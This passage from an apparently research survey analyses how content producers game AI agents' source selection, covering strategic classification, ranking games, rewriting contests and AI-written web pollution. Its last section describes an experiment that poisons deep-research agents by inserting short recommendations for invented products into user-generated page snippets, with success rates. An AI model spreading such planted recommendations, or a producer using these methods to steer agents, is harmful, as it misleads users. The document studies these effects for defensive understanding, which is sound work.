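Even a small error in producers' guess about the bar can make the agent reject many good producers. Suppose the agent sets its bar at 0.85 but producers believe it is 0.84. Everyone who games stops at 0.84 and fails, so the agent rejects all the good producers between 0.60 and 0.85, a quarter of all producers. If producers guess 0.86 instead, those who game clear the bar, and the agent loses only the good producers below 0.61, who wrongly think the bar is not worth the effort to reach.

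Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Hiding a rule designed to resist gaming raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. With few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed an approval they would have received under a published rule. People with few contacts on the site were especially disadvantaged because they had seen fewer decisions.

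These results apply to a builder that sets a high bar because it expects gaming and then hides the bar, so they don't show that secrecy always fails. If producers knew nothing about the score, the agent could set the bar at 0.60 and sort them perfectly. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the price of opacity was negative, and Hardt and colleagues accept that good classification may sometimes require secrecy. A builder could also allow for producers' mistakes if it knew what they believed. GEO advisers tell clients what they think agents reward, so a builder could learn a good deal about those beliefs by reading their advice.

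### Randomness

A builder can also publish the rule but leave the outcome partly to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of the subjects are qualified and have a high score. The others have a low score, but can raise it to match with effort equal to half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule has to treat both groups alike, so it is right only 50% of the time. If the rule instead accepts everyone with a high score and half of those with a low score, raising the score increases a subject's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth no more than the effort, so nobody benefits from imitating the qualified, and accuracy rises to 75%.

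When gaming is too cheap for a fixed quality bar to work, an agent can make fewer mistakes by accepting producers at random, with better odds for higher scores. Suppose raising the score by one unit costs 1. Every producer can then afford to reach the maximum, and the best fixed rule is to reject everyone, which is a mistake for 40% of them. Suppose the agent instead accepts each producer with a probability equal to its score minus 0.2 (or zero, if the score is below 0.2). An extra 0.1 of score then costs 0.1 and adds 0.1 to the chance of being chosen, so producers gain nothing by gaming, and mistakes fall to 24%. But even a perfect producer is now rejected one time in five, which its would-be customers may find hard to accept.

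Braverman and Garg show that such a rule is also hard to sustain. Once everyone reports honestly, the decision-maker can do better by dropping the lottery and accepting exactly those above 0.6. They prove that the decision-maker has this incentive under every random rule that beats the best fixed rule. They suggest adding noise to the features instead, for example by limiting what the decision-maker can see, since it is easier to promise not to collect information than to promise not to use it. In some of their examples, noise made decisions both more accurate and fairer between groups.

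LLM agents already behave a little like random rules. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, an agent spread its purchases over several products, and a better rating raised a product's chances without guaranteeing a sale. This should discourage gaming when the added chance of a sale is worth less than the effort or money needed to get it. But nobody designed those probabilities to discourage gaming, and sellers would still have good reason to fake a tag that raised a product's chance from 10% to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

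### How well does the theory fit AI agents?

The standard model assumes that producers know the rule, but agents' rules are hidden. A determined producer can still learn a good approximation from an engine's feedback, as *AgenticGEO* did. Most producers get far less feedback. Like the loan applicants with few contacts, they will often spend money on changes that don't help.

Perfectly informed producers would also behave in ways real ones seldom do. With a bar at 0.85, the model predicts many producers at exactly 0.85 and none between 0.60 and 0.85. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt object in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that fully rational subjects produce sudden jumps like this, which are often absent from real data. The exact numbers in such examples are therefore less reliable than the direction in which they move.

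A more serious difficulty is that the theory needs a cost for every possible change, and nobody has a natural cost function for text. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a near-optimal rule when costs are *separable*, which roughly means that each state, such as owning 50 or 100 books, has its own cost regardless of how the subject reached it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that this makes changing between any two states free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

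The cost of rewriting a page depends little on how much of it changes, because polishing a paragraph with an LLM costs about the same as replacing it. In the bar example, a small flat fee would let every producer reach the top score. But giving up something the producer needs is still expensive. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, they based the cost on the income a spammer would lose by changing a message, for instance by removing a link to malware. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were only roughly right. Similarly, a fraudster who runs a fake copy of a real shop can reword every product description but has to keep the checkout page that takes the money, so an agent should give more weight to who receives the payment than to how the page reads.

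Retraining also requires the builder to find out which choices were good. A bank eventually learns who repaid a loan, but the builder of a shopping agent may never learn whether the earbuds it chose sounded good. If the builder retrains the agent only on what users accepted or bought, the agent may settle on a rule that is good at persuading them. The model also considers each producer separately, but agents often choose one product from several, so a rival's rewrite can change what it takes to win.

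The theory's clearest warning is that gaming can get worse when one policy serves many users, because producers pay for a rewrite once but it works on everyone who uses the same agent. In the bar example, gaming costs 4 per unit and being chosen is worth 1. If the agent's user base doubles and the cost of gaming stays the same, being chosen is worth 2, producers will add as much as 0.5, and no bar below the maximum score can keep the bad ones out. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves a more general version, in which higher stakes make a signal reveal more about people's skill at gaming and less about their underlying quality. It also shows that a signal can become less informative for its existing users when more observers start to use it. A second company's agent that rewards the same statistics or reviews could therefore make the first company's agent worse.

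A builder with most of the market would have a reason to protect a signal by giving it less weight, as in the drop from 0.68 to 0.59. If a small builder did this alone, its users would get worse answers, because producers would keep gaming the signal to be chosen by other builders' agents. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing decision-makers to end up at the stable weight, and suggest that it might take government intervention or collusion to move them to the better one.

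## Does competition among producers reach a stable point?

When producers compete for a few places among an agent's sources, each rewrite can prompt rivals to rewrite their own pages. Whether this competition settles depends on the agent's rule for choosing sources, and researchers have worked out the answer for several simple rules.

### When the best ranking makes the pages worse

Search engines have long ranked pages by how likely they are to be relevant to the query, a rule called the *probability ranking principle*. No other order serves users better if the pages are fixed, all users value the same things and one page's relevance doesn't depend on another's. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved that the principle can fail once authors respond to the ranking.

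The argument works with two publishers who each write one page about earbuds. Suppose two thirds of searches are about sound and one third about battery life. A page devoted to the searcher's topic is worth 1 to the searcher, a page that covers both is worth 0.8, and a page on the wrong topic is worth 0. The publisher whose page ranks first earns an amount equal to the page's value to the searcher.

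An engine that follows the principle always ranks a dedicated page above a mixed one. If both publishers write about sound, each earns half of 2/3, or 0.33. A publisher that switched to battery life would also earn 0.33, and one that switched to a mixed page would win only the battery searches and earn 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27. Neither would earn more by switching, so people who ask about batteries find nothing. The average search is worth 0.67.

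Now suppose the engine puts a mixed page above a sound page in one out of three searches about sound. If one publisher writes a mixed page and the other writes about sound, both earn 0.44, and neither gains by changing. The average search is then worth 0.89. A strict ranking of the same two pages would raise that to 0.93, but the publisher of the mixed page would then go back to writing about sound. The new game has another equilibrium, in which both publishers choose between the two kinds of page at random, and the average search there is still worth 0.83.

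Strict ranking can also waste talent. Suppose one reviewer writes very well about both earbuds and headphones, and another writes almost as well about earbuds but knows nothing about headphones. If the first is slightly better on earbuds than on headphones, she writes about earbuds and wins every earbud search, and nobody covers headphones. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that users can lose nearly half of the achievable value this way. They propose tossing a coin whenever the weaker page is at least about 68% as good as the stronger one. The first reviewer would then win only half of the earbud searches, so she would switch to headphones. With two publishers, this rule guarantees at least 59% of the achievable value.

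Randomness doesn't always help. When each page covers one topic and both publishers write equally well, no rule has a better guarantee than strict ranking. The model also assumes that whatever satisfies the user benefits the publisher, so it doesn't account for publishers who game the ranking.

### The undercutting cycle

Publishers more often adjust a page gradually than switch topics. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) represents each page as a point in space. Many search systems do the same, converting texts to lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The user's question is also a point, and the nearer a page is to it, the more relevant the page. As in Dekel and colleagues' formula, a publisher's payoff is its chance of coming first minus a penalty for drift.

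Suppose the ideal page is at 1 and two producers, A and B, both start at 0. The producer whose page is closer to 1 wins a prize of 1, and they split it if they tie. Each producer's payoff falls by twice the squared distance of its page from 0. The producers take turns moving in steps of 0.1.

| Move | A's page | B's page | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
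| A edges ahead | 0.1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| B passes A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| *Three moves later* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| B passes A | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| A passes B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.72 |
| B gives up | 0.7 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A drifts back | 0.1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

To pass A again, B would have to move to 0.8, where the penalty for drift is 1.28 and the prize is still 1. B does better by returning to its original page. A then has no rival nearby, so it retreats as far as it can without losing the lead, and the race restarts from the second row. Madmon and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium, even if the producers can move by any amount.

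Users get good pages only for part of each cycle. If a page's value is 1 minus its squared distance from the ideal, the winning page's value rises from 0.19 to 0.91 and then drops sharply. It averages 0.64.

The race can end if producers lose little by drifting from what they want to publish. If the penalty is 0.4 times the squared distance, both producers can move all the way to 1 and stay there, because half the prize is more than the penalty. Each then keeps 0.1, compared with 0.5 if neither had moved, much as in the camera makers' prisoner's dilemma. An LLM makes rewriting easier, but it doesn't reduce what a producer loses by no longer publishing what it wanted to.

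### Rules that let producers settle

The race happens because a tiny step past a rival wins the whole prize. An agent can remove that jump by spreading its choices. One way is the *softmax* rule, which has the same form as the formula for purchases in the mock shop:

r_i = exp(−β · d_i) / Σ exp(−β · d_j)

Here r_i is page i's chance of coming first, d_i is its distance from the target (in this example, the squared distance), and β sets how strongly the rule favours near pages. As β grows, softmax approaches winner-takes-all. Another option is a *linear* rule:

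r_i = 1/n + m · (average distance of the other pages − d_i)

where n is the number of pages and m is at most 1/n, which keeps every chance between 0 and 1.

Madmon and colleagues proved that producers always settle under the linear rule, because it creates a *potential game*. In such a game, one function, called the potential, tracks everybody's incentives. Whenever a producer changes its page, the potential changes by exactly as much as that producer's payoff. With m = 1/2, the potential in the two-producer example is

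φ = −½(1 − x_A)² − 2x_A² − ½(1 − x_B)² − 2x_B²

where x_A and x_B are the positions of the two pages. If A moves from 0 to 0.2, its payoff rises by 0.10 wherever B is, and φ rises by 0.10 too. A cycle is impossible, because φ would have to return to its starting value after rising at every move. φ also has a maximum, so if producers ignore gains below some small amount, they must stop after a limited number of moves. At that point nobody can gain more than that small amount by moving alone. Producers don't need to find their best response for this to work, since any sequence of worthwhile improvements leads to a stopping point.

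The softmax rule has no such function unless it ignores relevance altogether, and Madmon and colleagues found a game in which two publishers using it can circle forever. But it often settles anyway. In the two-producer example, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Position of the pages | Value to the user | Producers' total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | The leader cycles between 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.64 (average) | 0.30 (average) |
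| Softmax with β = 6 | Both at 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Linear with m = 1/2 | Both at 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The linear rule is stable here partly because it gives producers little reason to move. Producers keep most of the prize, and users get much worse pages than the average one in the endless race. A fairly strong softmax avoids the race and serves users slightly better.

Madmon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated 500 random games between two publishers at each of several drift costs. Most games never settled under winner-takes-all, but they always did under softmax and linear rules. With a β of 5 or 10, softmax gave users more relevant pages than winner-takes-all, though it left publishers worse off. The failures to settle may be partly due to the fixed steps in which the simulated publishers moved. In most of those games, both publishers could have stopped exactly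 at the target, where half the prize would have covered their costs, but their steps rarely landed there.

### When the answer moves too

A search engine ranks pages against a question that stays the same. An AI agent writes its answer partly from the pages themselves, so publishers who want a citation are chasing a target that they also move. Dekel and colleagues add this to Madmon and colleagues' model. A publisher's chance of being cited first now depends on how near its page is to the answer:

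y = α · (average of the k pages nearest the question) + (1 − α) · z

The answer y is a point in the same space as the pages. The agent uses k pages, α is the weight on them, and z is the answer the model would produce without them. If α is 0 and z matches the question, this setup becomes the earlier model with a fixed target.

A publisher can now win by pulling the answer towards its own page. Suppose an agent averages three pages, at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, uses none of its own knowledge, and gives the whole prize to the page nearest the answer. All three pages were originally at 0.5, and each publisher is penalised by the squared distance of its page from there. The first publisher moves to 0.8, halfway between the other two. The average becomes 0.8, which matches its page. The second then moves to 0.85, halfway between 0.8 and 0.9, and the answer follows. The third moves to 0.825. The pages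 bunch closer together around 0.83, but each move still wins the whole prize, so nobody has a reason to stop. The user's question has no influence on where the pages end up, so if the ideal answer was at 0.2, the contest has moved the agent's answer further from it.

Dekel and colleagues worked out which rules can prevent endless movement:

| Rule for citations | Agent uses every page | Agent uses only the nearest pages |
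| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | Some games have no equilibrium | Some games have no equilibrium |
| Softmax | Can cycle when β is high | Can cycle when β is high |
| Linear | Always settles | Can cycle |

The linear rule no longer guarantees that producers will settle when the agent uses a shortlist, because a page entering or leaving the shortlist can change the answer abruptly. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three publishers and a shortlist of two, in which eight profitable moves return all the publishers to where they started. Agents that search the open web always use shortlists, so none of the three rules guarantees that their producers will settle. A company whose agent reads only its own manuals, or pages from a handful of licensed publishers, might be able to use every page instead of a shortlist.

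The researchers simulated 500 games with five publishers for each setting, stopping each game after 1,000 rounds. Winner-takes-all games almost never settled. Softmax and linear games always settled when the agent used all five pages, but less often when its shortlist was shorter.

But winner-takes-all, the unstable rule, often served users better than softmax or linear. Its answers fitted the question better, and its citations fitted the answer better. However, its answers were less relevant when the agent gave no weight to its own knowledge. Publishers did much worse under winner-takes-all because they had to make extreme changes to be cited at all. Overall, winner-takes-all did best when the researchers gave publishers little weight relative to users, softmax when they gave publishers a lot, and linear when the weights were more even.

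Stability may not have to reduce relevance for users, because some of the loss may have come from rewarding relevance too weakly. The main comparison used a weak softmax, with a β of 1, whereas the settings that served users well in Madmon and colleagues' simulations were much stronger.

How much the agent relied on publishers' pages involved a similar trade-off. When it relied on them more, publishers changed them less and citations matched the answers better, but the answers fitted the question less well. Using two pages instead of one improved the answers, but adding more made them worse because the extra pages were less relevant.

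### Quality and specialisation

These models start from a page that already exists. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) instead studies producers who decide what to make, such as musicians who want Spotify to recommend their songs. Each producer chooses a quality and a genre, and the system shows each user the item that suits them best.

There is no equilibrium in which every producer sticks to one quality level, because if two are tied, either can win by raising its quality slightly. But there is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which producers choose at random and none gains by changing its probabilities. Suppose two producers compete for one user, who is worth 1, and producing quality *q* costs *q*. Each then picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A producer that picks 0.6 wins 60% of the time and spends 0.6, so it breaks even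 on average, as it would with any other quality in that range. Even in this equilibrium, the winner and its quality keep changing.

In this model, adding producers can lower the quality of the best item. With two producers, the better item has an average quality of 0.67. Jagadeesan and colleagues' formula implies that the best item's average quality falls to 0.60 with three producers and approaches 0.50 as the number grows. Each producer is less likely to recover its costs, so it usually invests less, and the larger number of items doesn't make up for that.

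Whether producers specialise depends on how expensive it is to please different users at once. Suppose half of the users care only about sound and the other half only about battery life. An item's cost is its overall quality raised to a power β (a different β from the one in softmax), where overall quality is the square root of sound² + battery². Earbuds that score 1 on one feature and 0 on the other cost 1. Earbuds that score 1 on both cost 1.41 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 2.83 if β is 3. When β is above 2, one product that satisfies both groups costs more than two specialised ones, and producers begin to specialise at this same threshold. The threshold is higher if the two groups' tastes overlap, but it doesn't depend on the number of producers.

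Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that producers make no profit on average when they all make the same genre, but can profit when they specialise, because fewer rivals compete for the same users. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya and Vangala, 2024) also found that competition leads each producer to specialise in a single feature.

AI agents could weaken that effect. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, if all users have the same tastes, producers all make content in the same genre and compete only on quality. An agent that applies one set of preferences to all its users should push producers in the same direction, even if those users' tastes differ. An agent that knows what each user cares about would leave more room for specialists.

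Simple relevance ranking can work fairly well over time, according to *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023). The result requires users' choices to be partly random and the platform to show them a reasonable number of alternatives. Those conditions fit a person browsing ten recommended videos better than one whose agent buys a single pair of earbuds.

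Generative AI may also change the mix of content that producers offer. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform where every creator can use the same AI model, and at equilibrium none strictly prefers to work by hand. No payment scheme of the type the paper studies can restore the undistorted mix unless the AI model's output matches that mix perfectly, which is impossible in practice, according to the paper.

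### What the models leave out

All these models keep the agent's rule for choosing sources fixed. If the agent's builder changes that rule, a stable point may disappear or a race may end. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models a repeated game in which the platform acts too.

In the models of Madmon and colleagues and of Dekel and colleagues, producers also know exactly what the user wants and how the agent chooses. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less-informed producers would reach a stable point more easily. Having less information could slow the competition, since a producer that can't tell how far ahead its rival is can't pass it by the smallest possible margin. But it could also lead a producer to overshoot, or to keep changing a page it should have left alone.

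In both models, a publisher gains only from its chance of coming first, but in practice a page cited third still gets some visitors. Neither model lets new producers enter, but a real spammer whose site fails can open another.

Both models treat a page as a point, which makes the mathematics possible but leaves out whether the page is true. An accurate review and an invented one can be equally close to a question, and the models would then rate them as equally good for the user. Competition could therefore settle on pages that look perfectly relevant but are full of false claims.

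## What happens to quality over many rounds?

Researchers have studied how repeated competition affects writing by having people or language models edit real texts, see how the texts rank, and edit them again.

### Students who copied the winners

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, had 52 students compete for rank on 31 search queries over eight rounds. Each student competed on three queries, usually against four others, and wrote a text of up to 150 words for each. Good ranks raised their course grades. From the second round on, the students saw how everyone's previous texts had ranked, but not how the ranking worked. They could borrow parts of each other's texts, but keyword-stuffed texts lost their rank and exact copies came last.

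Losers gradually made their texts more like those of earlier winners. The researchers looked at texts that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. On measures such as the share of common words, these texts moved towards the winners' values whether they had started above or below them. They also tended to become more repetitive and to use more of the query's words. A program that used changes like these, without knowing the ranking rule, could predict with 87.8% accuracy which of the previous round's losers would win next. Predicting that they would all lose again was 75.3% accurate.

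Imitating the winner makes sense for an author who can't see the ranking rule. Suppose the ranking depends on how often a text mentions battery life, and scores peak at some unknown number of mentions and fall on either side. If a text with two mentions loses to one with six, the best number must be above two. Cutting mentions can't help the loser, while adding some brings the text closer to the winner's. Raifer and colleagues proved that small moves toward the winner's text minimise an author's worst possible regret on learning the true rule, and that a winner should change nothing. But they didn't measure whether the contest made the texts better or worse for readers.

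### Language models as authors

In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) entered GPT-4o in similar contests. They tried 192 versions of its instructions, which included past texts and rankings, and kept two of the best. One gave the model whole ranked lists and the other gave it pairs of texts. In rounds five to seven of a live contest over 15 queries, bots using these two versions competed with students who didn't know bots were taking part.

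Both bots gained more places than the students did. Human judges found 80% of the bots' texts relevant, compared with about 65% of the students'. Only one bot did better than its student rivals on quality. The judges accepted 91% of texts by the bot that saw whole lists, compared with 73% of its rivals' texts. They accepted 82% of the other bot's texts, compared with 93% of its rivals'. The two groups of students differed by 20 percentage points, so the comparison depends heavily on which students a bot faced.

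Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, ran much longer contests between language models only. Four or five copies of one small model, each with its own persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 queries. The models imitated winners even more than students had. When five copies of Google's Gemma 2 competed, only about half of their texts were still distinct by the end. But after seven rounds with four authors, the difference from students was small. The models averaged 3.6 to 3.75 distinct texts and the students 3.8.

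Crowd workers judged whether the winning texts were valid, keyword-stuffed or spam. In the five-author contests, quality tended to fall slightly over the rounds. Telling the models not to copy each other kept more texts distinct, but in most rounds the texts were less relevant and of lower quality. Copying may have helped readers here by spreading the better texts. The choice of language model affected the contests much more than the choice among three ranking functions.

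These authors were small models following written instructions. In *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), models trained on the results of ranking contests beat instructed ones by a wide margin, even under ranking functions they hadn't trained on. *Content Promotion as a Strategic Game* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues) proposes developing automated publishers with multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several models learn by competing. Contests between such publishers could be much fiercer.

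### Twenty rounds against one ranker

A text can be free of spam and still be wrong or incomplete. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used a broader measure of quality in a simulation where whole collections of pages adapt to one AI ranker. Each round has up to four steps:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the five to ten pages for each question. It does this five times with the pages in a different order, and the simulation averages the ranks.
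2. **Find what winners share.** A program measures 25 features of each page, such as its length, headings, citations and similarity to the question. A logistic regression picks the five features that best separate the top 10% of pages from the rest. The winners' average on each feature becomes a target.
3. **Rewrite.** Each losing page has about a 29% chance of being selected. GPT-5.4 mini rewrites the selected pages towards the targets, with instructions to keep the facts. Winners stay as they are.
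4. **Evaluate.** At the start and every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the pages from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The researchers used 20 questions in each of the six domains of Puerto and colleagues' benchmark and repeated the 20 rounds with five random seeds. A page that never won would go through about six rewrites. The three models come from different companies, which reduces the risk that the judge favours its own style. The ranking was also a fair measure of visibility. When Gemini wrote answers from the pages, a cited page had outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

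The main result is a rank correlation:

ρ = Spearman(closeness to the winners' profile, quality score)

Spearman's correlation compares two orderings of the pages, one by closeness to the winners' profile and one by quality. It is 1 if the orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Domain | ρ, start → end | Quality, start → end | Similarity between pages, start → end |
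| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web questions | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, so looking like a winner became an even weaker sign of quality. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each domain, all six would fall by chance only one time in 64. Average quality barely changed, from 2.82 to 2.79. Meanwhile, the 25 features identified the winners more accurately than before.

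About four fifths of the fall had happened by round five. In News, ρ rose to 0.191 at round 15, above its starting value, and then dropped to 0.060 at round 20. These figures give no reason to expect another 20 rounds to lower ρ by as much again.

### What the controls rule out

In the first of two controls, Gao and colleagues froze the pages and kept ranking them. Because the pages were fixed, the similarity between them couldn't change, which rules out repeated ranking as a cause of changes in the collection. The paper doesn't report ρ for the frozen pages, which would have been more useful because it would show how much the correlation drifts without rewriting.

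In the second control, GPT-5.4 mini kept rewriting, but towards random targets. The correlation changed by +0.001 in Retail, +0.014 in Debate and −0.036 in News, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the targets came from winners. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, though it might explain about a third of it in News.

The Debate comparison is less reliable than it looks. The control started at a ρ of 0.009 and the main experiment at 0.104. The random targets may account for some of that gap, but another Debate run, which differed only in how pages were selected for rewriting, started at 0.050. No pages had been rewritten at that point, so differences between runs can be nearly as large as the average fall.

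The correlations were also weak from the start. At a ρ of 0.12, closeness to the winners' profile accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in quality ranks, and this fell to about 0.3% by the end. Copying winners was therefore a poor way to improve quality even before anyone adapted. However, ρ doesn't test the ranking directly, because Gemini may have responded to good qualities that the 25 features miss.

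The quality scores also have weaknesses. Three people rated 60 of the pages, and their scores had a moderate correlation of 0.58 with Claude's. Claude saw only the question and the page, so it couldn't look anything up. A separate audit found invented material in 3.4% of 3,472 rewrites. If such errors occur at random, nearly one in five pages rewritten six times will pick up at least one, and Claude could easily miss it.

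Finally, the ranker in CHASE never changes, and the simulated authors respond to the latest ranking without planning ahead or anticipating rivals. CHASE therefore shows authors adapting to a ranker, but not coevolution. Xu and colleagues' repeated game comes closer, because the platform also acts.

### When the pages stay the same

An agent's choices can get worse even if no page gets worse. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation called WildRegistry, in which an agent chooses among 100 websites by reading short profiles that the sites write about themselves. The agent sees a site's documents only after choosing the site. The researchers replayed real search requests over 60 active days and let ten of the sites revise their profiles, while the documents stayed fixed.

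The ten sites gained 48.6% more exposure in the agent's answers. The agent's score for choosing sites well fell from 51.9 to 50.7 out of 100. In two full repeats, it fell by 0.4 and 1.2 points, so the harm is small and its size uncertain. The profiles hardly changed in the last 20 days, which suggests the contest had settled with the agent choosing slightly worse sites than before.

Guo and colleagues explain the loss with a simple formula:

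ΔJ = α · (r⁺ − r⁻)

Here α is the share of an answer's citations that moves from one site to another, r⁺ is the relevance of the new source, r⁻ is that of the old one, and ΔJ is the change in the user's score. If a fifth of the citations move from a source of relevance 3 to one of relevance 1, the new site gains that fifth and the user's score falls by 0.4. The sites' objective includes only the gain. In one case, Academia.edu added a line to its profile recommending itself for questions about "research, sustainability". The agent then chose the site for a question about golf tourism in Spain, although it had repeatedly cited nothing from the site on similar questions.

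### Does content become more alike?

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes authors copying winners in contests among people, among bots, and between the two, and warns that this copying makes content less diverse. CHASE found almost no such effect. Similarity between pages rose by at most 0.014 on a scale where 1 means identical, and it fell in Retail.

The difference probably comes from what authors could copy. In the ranking contests, they read the winning texts and could borrow whole sentences. In CHASE, the rewriting model received targets such as a number of paragraphs and had to keep each page's facts. Two headphone reviews can have the same layout and still describe different headphones. CHASE's similarity measure also compares meaning, so it might not detect pages that became similar only in style.

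Diversity can also fall because AI-written pages crowd out the rest, without any author responding to a ranking. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had GPT-5 nano combine them into new articles full of likely search terms. They added one article per question in each of 20 rounds. With a ranker that matches words, the results were:

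| AI-written share of all pages | Share of the top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 68% |

An LLM ranker gave similar results, as might be expected from models' preference for AI-written text. Accuracy held up partly because about 67% of the new articles were correct, compared with 52% of the Google results they took their facts from. But the experiment didn't test what happens when there are no fresh human pages to summarise.

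Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with deliberately misleading articles. By the end, these articles made up 19% of the top ten with the word-matching ranker, but nearly none of it with the LLM ranker. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, and accuracy with the word-matching ranker fell only from 68% to 66%. However, the articles were not revised after being rejected, whereas a real propagandist might revise theirs.

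Answers can also become uniform. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing answers from retrieved documents.) They asked GPT-5.2 ten times for the best Twitch streamers. Some names appeared in every answer and others in only one or two. They then turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the sources with it, and repeated the process. After five rounds, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. One streamer who was originally in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone. Repeated runs ended with different lists, so which streamers remained depended partly on chance.

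Of 1,528 simulations with models from three companies, 79.6% ended with essentially the same answers every time. In the largest test of a more realistic version, where the models' own articles competed with the original sources in a search, the share of questions with uniform answers rose from 7% to 74%. No similar change occurred without those articles. The models also cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles warranted, even after the researchers accounted for quality.

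The simulations added no new human writing, and adding some would probably slow the process. They also fed each model articles based on its own answers to the same question, a much tighter loop than on the open web. But real sources do include AI text. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, found that a detection program classed 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written, and 42.7% in June. Those pages could have come from any model, and detectors make mistakes.

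Graphite also found that the share of new online articles written mainly by AI stayed near 50% for the five quarters up to early 2026. It suspects that publishers limited such articles because they do badly in search. If so, real search engines resist AI-written articles better than the rankers in Yu and colleagues' experiment did. Even so, the AI-written share of ChatGPT's sources rose between January and June.

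## What has been seen on the live web?

Simulations can show that producers could influence agents, but not how often they succeed. On the live web, attempts, exposure and influence are easy to confuse. An *attempt* is content that somebody publishes to win an agent's choice, so a count of spam pages is evidence of attempts. *Exposure* means that the content reaches an agent, usually because a search returns it, and a citation is evidence of exposure. *Influence* means that the agent then answers or acts differently. It is harder to establish because an investigator has to know what the agent would have done without the content.

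### Pages that anyone can edit

*User-generated content* means posts, reviews and comments that anyone can add to a site they do not own. Producers can use it to gain exposure easily, since a popular discussion thread may already rank well in search. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how often *deep-research agents* rely on such content. These agents run many searches for a single question and write a long report with citations.

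The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding a good brunch. They chose topics where community advice is useful and someone could benefit from manipulation, so their figures don't represent all searches. In three open research systems, sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the pages retrieved. For two commercial agents, the researchers could see only citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's agent may retrieve more user-generated content than it cites.

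The same pages kept turning up. One of the open systems retrieved the same product video for 11 differently worded questions, and Gemini cited one video about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, 19 times. One comment on such a page could therefore reach agents through many questions, without its producer having to guess how users will word them.

To test for influence, Zhang and colleagues ran the open systems on real Google results but changed one result before it reached the agent. For each topic, they took the editable page that the system retrieved most often and added to its search snippet about 13 words recommending an invented product or service. Because the product or service didn't exist, any mention of it in a report had to come from the added words. In each row below, multiplying the first two percentages gives the third, as in Martinez's formula for citations.

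| System | Altered page returned | Mentioned, if returned | Mentioned in all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

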